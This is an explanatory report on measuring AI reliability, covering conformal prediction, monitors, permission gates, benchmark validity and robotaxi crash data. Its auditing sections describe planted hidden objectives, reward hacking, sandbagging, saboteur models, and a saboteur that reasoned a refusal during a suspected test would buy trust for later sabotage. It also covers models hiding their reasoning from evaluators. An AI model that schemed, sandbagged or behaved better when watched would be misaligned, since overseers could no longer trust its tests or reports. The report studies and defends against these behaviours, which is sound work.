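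The formula assumes that repeated answers fail independently, although they all come from one model. Three design choices made the errors more independent. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so errors in reasoning could not build up over a long conversation. The software generated a new answer for each vote, with a little randomness. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong. When the software repaired the format instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

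In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. By the rule of three, the true rate of such double errors could still be as high as about three per 10,000 moves. A few moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move has one right answer, and the model nearly always finds it. On the questions about Colombian law, the most popular answer was sometimes a shared error, and adding more votes makes such an answer more likely to win.

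### Declining to answer

A system that can't answer correctly may still avoid giving a wrong answer by abstaining. Pan and colleagues count abstaining or passing the case to a person as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. A system that always abstains is never wrong but is useless, so evaluators need to report how often a system answers as well as how often its answers are right.

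The system also needs a rule for when to abstain. An agent's stated confidence is one possible signal, though the Princeton study found that even well-calibrated agents may not be more confident when they succeed. Conformal prediction turns any such signal into a statistical guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction:

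1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from smallest to largest.
4. For a new input, output every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

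Suppose the supermarket scale has nine such photographs and the shop accepts an error rate of 20%. The scale gave the correct fruit these probabilities: 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores run from 0.02 to 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the scale lists every fruit with a probability of at least 0.30. If a new photograph gets 0.55 for lime, 0.35 for lemon and 0.10 for orange, the set is lime and lemon, and the scale shows both for the customer to choose from.

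The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee holds because the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine. When the ten scores are ranked, the new one is equally likely to be in any position, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth smallest of the other nine. This reasoning doesn't depend on how good the model is, though a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

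The 80% is an average over all photographs, so the scale's accuracy may differ when its set contains only one fruit. The shop would want to know its accuracy in those cases before letting it print a price without asking. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem. One earlier method limits the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 5% and the model answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong. The paper's method aims instead to control the error rate among the questions the model answers.

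Free text adds another difficulty because a correct answer can be worded in more ways than anyone can list. Researchers can accept any answer that meets a looser standard, but the guarantee then applies to that standard, which an incomplete or misleading answer may also meet.

### How the guarantee fails

Suppose a larger calibration set gives the scale 90% coverage, made up of 95% for loose fruit and 70% for bagged fruit, with bags in 20% of the photographs:

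0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

If the shop starts handing out free bags and their share rises to 60%, coverage falls to 80%, even though the scale hasn't changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this effect and its opposite, in which a shift towards easier cases makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found in a COVID-19 case study that the scores had risen sharply on the tasks where coverage collapsed.

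The guarantee can fail even when the inputs stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the precision of the stored weights. They tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

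The scale example shows how temperature can do this. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The photograph with 0.55 for lime, 0.35 for lemon and 0.10 for orange now gets 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Lemon falls below the cut-off of 0.30 and drops out of the set, so the set is now wrong if the fruit was a lemon.

Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the size of the effect varied with the model and the test, and that some mismatches even raised coverage. A developer can calibrate separately for every combination of settings and use the most cautious cut-off. This restores the guarantee for those combinations but makes the sets larger, and it doesn't cover settings the developer left out or a change in the inputs.

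### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because unfamiliar inputs cause so many failures, developers often add an out-of-distribution detector. It scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set the threshold so that at most a fraction α of normal inputs cause a false alarm, but it gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches.

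Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a system that takes many readings. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a simulated underwater vehicle that predicts the vehicle's heading and raises an alarm when the sensor reading is too far from the prediction. The sensor takes 50 readings a second, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 2.5 false alarms a second, and a rate of 1% would mean one every two seconds. Sharp turns can cause more false alarms because they produce unusual readings even when nothing is wrong.

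Kwon and colleagues have three language models vote on whether each alarm is real. If at least two dismiss it, the system can retrain or recalibrate the monitor so that it no longer reacts to what triggered the alarm. This saves engineers from reviewing every alarm. However, two of the three models are Llama models from Meta, and together they form a majority. If both make the same mistake, the system could ignore a real fault and make its monitor less sensitive to similar ones.

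### Detecting made-up answers

Researchers call a language model's made-up answers confabulations. A common way to detect them is to ask the same question several times and flag answers that disagree. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that this method can miss errors the model learned in training, because the model may repeat them every time.

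Gorbett and colleagues looked for errors by giving models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Among the claims that two models both accepted, as many as 37% were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The check misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

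They also trained a detector on the internal activity of 15 open models to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The detector scored 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

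These scores correspond to approximate false-alarm rates if suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false claims. A detector with a score of 0.82 that catches 80% of the false claims would then also flag about 33% of the true ones, and a detector with a score of 0.65 would flag about 62%. If 50 of every 1,000 accepted claims are false, the better detector catches 40 of them and raises about 310 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine is real. A detector like this can help decide which answers to check first, but it is too inaccurate to block answers automatically.

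### A simple controller that takes over

An alarm is much more useful if something dependable can take over. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly verified controller when necessary. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

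The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Engineers must therefore work out which states are recoverable, and the monitor must be able to check them. Consider a warehouse robot that travels at 2 metres per second and whose simple controller only brakes, at 1 metre per second squared. It needs

2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor must brake when an obstacle is 2.2 metres ahead. A few lines of code can check this rule, and engineers can prove that it works for stationary obstacles if the brakes and sensors do. It fails if the distance sensor can't see a glass door.

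The US Air Force uses the same principle in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, with a human pilot in the role of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path that an F-16 fighter would take in an emergency climb and compares it with a map of the terrain. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began installing it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. This evidence comes from field records rather than a controlled experiment, but the unconscious pilots would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

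### Permissions and reversible actions for software agents

Nobody can calculate a similar boundary for an agent that sends emails and changes bookings, because no formula determines whether an email will do harm. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts after cancelling one flight but before booking the next leaves the customer without a seat.

Developers can instead limit what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The specification lists which tools it may use, which actions it must not take, which actions a person must confirm and when it must stop. Separate software enforces these rules, so the agent cannot waive them. Developers should also record whether each change the agent makes can be undone.

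For an airline's agent, such a gate might allow refunds of up to $200 on the customer's own booking and send larger ones to an employee. The booking system could keep the old reservation until the new one is confirmed, and restore it if anything goes wrong. An email can't be recalled this way, so the agent might have to save it as a draft.

Such a gate checks whether an action is allowed, not whether it is right. If a customer is owed $50 and the agent refunds $150, the gate lets the refund through. This matters because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the Princeton tests. The limit does cap the loss from each mistake, and a daily limit can cap the total. Pan and colleagues offer their recommendations as engineering advice, not as an experimental result, so they don't show how many failures such gates prevent.

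### Human review

Many of these safeguards ultimately rely on a person's judgment. Kwon and colleagues note that a monitor can flag a fault in milliseconds, while engineers may need minutes or hours to assess it. People also tend to agree with the machine, which is known as automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists who classified breast X-rays with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to less than half. If the radiologists had judged independently, the suggestion would have made little difference. Reviewers in ordinary work know a system is usually right, so they may have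 even less reason to question it.

Adding a person doesn't reliably improve on the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most promising when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, as when a shop assistant can open the bag and look at the fruit.

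Reviewers can reduce their dependence on the machine by recording their own judgement before they see its answer. But this takes about as long as doing the work without the machine, so most organizations could do it only for a small share of decisions.

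## Testing the tests: evaluations tried against known faults

People can review only a small share of an AI system's decisions, so they depend heavily on evaluations carried out before release. An evaluation that finds no fault is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that was there. Suppose one model in five has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 80% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being faulty:

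0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

If the audit finds only 35% of faults, the chance is 14%. Researchers can't measure the detection rate on ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of those models' faults. They therefore measure it on models in which they have planted faults.

### Auditors against a planted fault

In a planted-fault study, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Anthropic did this with a version of Claude. Developers often train language models to get high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic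 called this "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

Four teams investigated the model, three of them with access to its weights and samples of its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to establish a detection rate or show how much the extra access helped.

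A later replication suggests that the result depends on details of the training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3, an open model, and tried two ways of getting it to reveal the objective without asking directly. In the original study, having the model write the user's next message instead of a reply exposed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on Llama 3.3.

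Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, whereas automated auditors can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists this limit on human auditors, along with differences in their skill and the difficulty of recruiting enough experts.

### Detection rates by method

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models for automated auditors to investigate. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then training it not to confess by one of two methods.

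The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
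| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

More information sometimes made the investigator perform worse. The changes meant to increase honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When given Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often.

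How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a sound model. The investigator also had ten guesses, which makes success easier than in a real audit, where somebody has to decide which suspicion to act on.

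*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

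The sabotaging models had no training in hiding what they did, so this was a basic test. The audit found all three, but that result is also statistically consistent with an audit that misses up to 63% of such models.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes ten methods. Those that used only the models' outputs had very little success. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity did somewhat better, until the team working against the detectors gave the models distracting quirks that caused false alarms. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. But this training also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting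 it.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on one behaviour, whereas natural faults develop during the main training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether this difference makes planted faults easier to find. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. Within each group of models, the quirk appeared about equally often, but tools that read internal activity varied widely in how well they detected it. Mixing the quirk into data from the model's original training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. Training a new model to imitate one with the quirk usually made it much harder to find.

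The usual detection rates may therefore be too high. But planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make some tools less effective. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that one published set of models scored 86% as high as the original model on a test of ordinary conversation. They also re-examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks and found that one tool, which converts internal activity into words, tended to reveal more of the quirk when a model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

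Detection rates for planted faults could thus be higher or lower than the rates for natural faults. They are most useful for comparing methods, and then only if the comparison covers several ways of planting the fault.

### How an average can hide a fault

Petri's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report omitted it for the other two saboteurs, whose average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Claude's released version, so the saboteurs stood out less. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

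Tests can also miss faults introduced by an update. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven faults in an airline's customer-service agent by changing its instructions or tools. A fault counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. A set of 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the seven, and a set of 90 generated by a language model detected one.

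One of the faults removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Before the change, the agent had passed three of the hand-written tasks that needed this tool, and afterwards it failed all three. But the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27, because results on other tasks vary from run to run. Even without this variation, the pass rate could have fallen by at most

3 / 50 = 6 percentage points

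which is below the threshold. If b of the tasks that a fault affects passed before the change, the fault can lower the pass rate on N tasks by at most b/N. Testers can calculate this limit in advance and see which faults their tests have no chance of detecting.

They can also score each group of related tasks separately. The pass rate fell by 43 points on the seven tasks that involved cancellations. But when Yadav repeated these tasks, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, so the real drop was probably smaller. This was a small pilot by one researcher, and the same language model played the agent, the customer and the judge.

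### Wrong answer keys

A test can also mark correct behaviour as wrong. The Princeton reliability study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found errors in the other 24. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the problems. If all 24 tasks marked correct behaviour as wrong, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set.

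*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares results with and without the faulty tasks. Removing them substantially raised accuracy for all the agents and improved calibration. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys don't explain the agents' weaknesses in those two areas.

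*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) used its own list of errors. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 55% without the tasks that had wrong answers, and to 60% without those that had faulty instructions for the simulated customer. The published figures imply that this list has 19 tasks, while the other has 24, so deciding which tasks are faulty is partly a matter of judgement.

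Such errors are common in other benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13% for mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and 42% for tests of safety and alignment, which often need complicated grading. Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on two well-known coding benchmarks by almost 10%.

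The 25.7% figure is uncertain because the inspecting agent also makes mistakes. On one benchmark, an earlier version of Claude found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently, and 58% of its findings matched their fixes. Some of its other findings were real problems that the maintainers had missed. A higher score after filtering is also weak evidence that the removed tasks were faulty, since removing tasks that were merely difficult would raise the score too.

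### How well automated graders agree with people

Even a task with a correct answer needs a reliable grader. For some tasks a short program can compare the output with the answer, but for others developers use more complex software or another language model.

*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of office-document tasks, compared its checking software with a manual review. The two agreed on 122 of 128 decisions (95%), and in the other six the software passed three bad outputs and failed three good ones. The researchers also planted 180 errors in documents, and the software caught 174.

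With the same 95% agreement, the share of bad outputs that the software misses can vary widely. If half of the 128 outputs were bad, three wrong passes would mean that it missed about 5% of the bad ones. If only 12 were bad, it would have missed a quarter of them. Evaluators therefore need to report wrong passes and wrong failures separately, along with the number of good and bad outputs.

When a language model does the grading, agreement can be lower. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts on coding tasks and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed an agent for leaving out details that the task didn't mention. Only one engineer reviewed each task, so the study doesn't show how often the engineers would have disagreed with each other.

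The two types of grader can also miss different faults. One of Yadav's planted faults made the airline agent transfer customers to a human all the time. A program that checked only the final state of the booking database barely detected this fault, because some tasks required no change to the database. The language model that read the conversations detected it.

Grading errors matter most when a system rarely fails. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks and its grader is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. The measured success rate is

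0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 94.1%

About five out of six recorded failures are the grader's mistakes, so the agent appears to fail about six times as often as it really does. People can check the recorded failures by hand. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes such an audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. But an audit of failures alone can't find bad outputs that the grader passed.

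### What a benchmark score measures

Even if a test's tasks and grading are perfect, its score may not measure what the name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the property the test is supposed to measure. For example, a mathematics exam written for people without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

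That example comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They and other experts, 29 reviewers in all, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.
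- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The review covers what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, so it can't show how many of the scores are misleading. A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The newest papers date from 2024, and the review left out tests that companies keep private. Still, the lack of statistical tests is easy to verify and fix.

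Researchers can check construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, by comparing benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from psychology. Convergent validity means that scores on several tests of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that those scores should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. If a mathematics score follows a reading score as closely as it follows other mathematics scores, it may mostly reflect general ability or skill at following instructions.

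### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include test questions and their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions but has memorized the answers to 30% of them. If the memorized questions are no easier than the rest, its score is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%

Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls. Bean and colleagues report that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped significantly when other researchers did this. They consider contamination the likely reason, though new questions can also turn out to be harder. The comparison also needs enough questions. With only 50 new ones, a model whose true score is 60% could score about 14 points higher or lower by chance, which is more than the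 12-point difference in question.

Contamination can be unintentional. Developers may fail to notice a copied question in their data, or may keep choosing techniques that do best on a popular benchmark until the model fits that benchmark too closely. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their data. Another option is to use tests that generate new questions each time.

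Agents with web access can also look up the answers during the test, even if the questions never appeared in their training data. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generated tasks partly for this reason.

### Models that recognize a test

A secret question can still look like a test question. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will be too favourable. Suppose it breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary conversations but never in one it recognizes as a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The measured rate is then

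0.2 × 5% = 1%

which is a fifth of the true rate.

In Anthropic's audit, somebody claiming emergency authority told one of the saboteur models to release another AI model without permission. It refused, which would have looked like good behaviour to anyone who hadn't read its written reasoning. There it had noted that the request might be a test, and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later.

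Evaluators may not be able to rely on models' written reasoning for long. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model could therefore recognize a test without leaving written evidence.

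Evaluators can make tests more realistic and see whether the results change. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) did this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, using Petri's tests for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They supplied Petri with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real products. This raised the tests' average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

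This is mild evidence that unrealistic tests had not been hiding much reward hacking. However, the experiment varied how realistic the tests were, not whether the models recognized them, and the models may have recognized many of the improved tests too. It also covered only one kind of misbehaviour. Comparing conversations in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't would be less informative, because a strange scenario can both reveal that it is a test and change how the model behaves.

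### Do test results predict behaviour in use?

The most direct check on an evaluation is its predictive validity, or how well its results forecast what a system does after release. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends tests that reflect real interactions with users. Only 31% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

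An audit like Petri's is a poor basis for forecasting how often a model will behave badly. It uses situations chosen to provoke bad behaviour, so its scores depend on which situations are chosen. Treutlein and colleagues therefore treat the scores as useful for comparing models but meaningless as absolute figures.

Replaying past conversations is better suited than an audit to estimating how often a model will misbehave in use. Evaluators take a real conversation, remove one of the old model's replies, have the new model write a replacement and grade it. Treutlein and colleagues replayed records of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to measure how often their saboteurs misbehaved. On coding work by ordinary users, the two saboteurs with subtler training committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of replies. The audit nevertheless found clear examples of sabotage by both, which showed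 that the behaviour existed but not how often it would occur.

Replayed conversations look realistic because nearly all the text comes from real use, which should make it harder for a model to recognize them as tests. But they reflect how people used the old model, and people may ask a better model to do different things. Replacing a single reply also hides mistakes that build up over many steps, because the old model produced the earlier steps. If a reply calls a tool, evaluators need to simulate the tool, or the replay could change real files or bookings.

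A developer can check the forecast by grading a sample of conversations from after the release in the same way. If replay found 20 failures in 10,000 replies and the later sample of 10,000 contains 60, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase could come from different requests or from longer conversations in which errors accumulate. Replaying the new conversations with the old model would help separate these causes, because a change in the requests should affect both models. Each release provides only one comparison, so a developer needs several releases to estimate how far off its forecasts usually are.

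## Records of systems in use: driving and medicine

Some of the best public records of how AI systems perform after release come from driving and medicine. US regulators require robotaxi companies to report their crashes, and hospitals record what happens to their patients, but both kinds of record are easy to misread.

### From a count to a rate

Between December 2017 and November 2019, the robotaxi company Waymo reported 224 disengagements on California's roads, events in which a test car left autonomous mode. Its competitor Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's about 98,000, so Zoox's rate per mile was seven times as high.

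The missing number is exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. It may be measured in miles for a car, patients for a diagnostic tool, and task-hours or tool calls for an agent. Pan and colleagues note that no public repository yet records agents' failures in the field together with their exposure.

A rate also needs a fair comparison group, one that works in similar conditions, counts the same events as failures and reports them about as often. Both rates must also use the same unit. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles, but those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. Waymo points out that a robotaxi fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate is comparable only with the 3.3 figure. Compared with the 1.9 figure, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would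 seem to crash almost 1.8 times as often.

### A trend in California's disengagements

Pan and colleagues used the California records to ask whether four companies' cars were improving. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β is the monthly change in its logarithm, so a negative β means improvement. Their estimates for the 479 disengagements give these monthly changes:

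| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo's β was −0.021. If that were the true trend, the rate would have fallen by about 40% in two years. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, β has a standard error of 0.011, so the decline is at the edge of statistical significance.

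But the Poisson model assumes that events happen independently, in which case the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so the monthly count should typically have differed from that average by about three. The actual variance was 2.03 times what the model predicts, a problem called overdispersion. Clustering is a likely cause, since a month on difficult streets can produce a run of disengagements that are not independent evidence. To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The two-year change could then be anything from a 72% fall to a 28% rise, so the records do not show that Waymo's cars improved.

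The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain the clusters. Changes in the fleet or its routes could also have produced the declines at Cruise and Pony AI. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and the count leaves out dangerous driving that nobody interrupts.

### Waymo's crashes over 271 million miles

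Cars without a driver can't be judged by how often a driver takes over, so the newer evidence comes from crashes. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below follow from the published reductions, and the intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as exact:

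| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of crashes with any injury. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

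The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a prediction of 169. These figures include crashes that another driver caused, and a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its researchers published an earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a scientific journal, and the company releases the data so others can repeat the calculation. The most useful check comes from researchers who built their own benchmark.

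### The insurers' institute's count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They studied 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles and human drivers drove about 222 billion in the same areas.

The main problem in comparing robotaxi crash rates with those of human drivers was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes. Researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

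This method depends on judgement, but the "maybe" cases probably make it conservative. Records showed police involvement in only 68% of "yes" crashes and 42% of "maybe" crashes.

Both analyses found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this fivefold gap, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues included the wider urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Teoh and colleagues may therefore have underestimated Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, where they found a reduction of only 35% for all crashes. But Waymo's figure depends on its model of how risk varies from street to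 street. The choice of benchmark adds more uncertainty than the narrow intervals in the table suggest.

Teoh and colleagues' figure for Austin, 3% above the human rate, is based on two crashes and means very little.

### Roads, empty cars and fatal crashes

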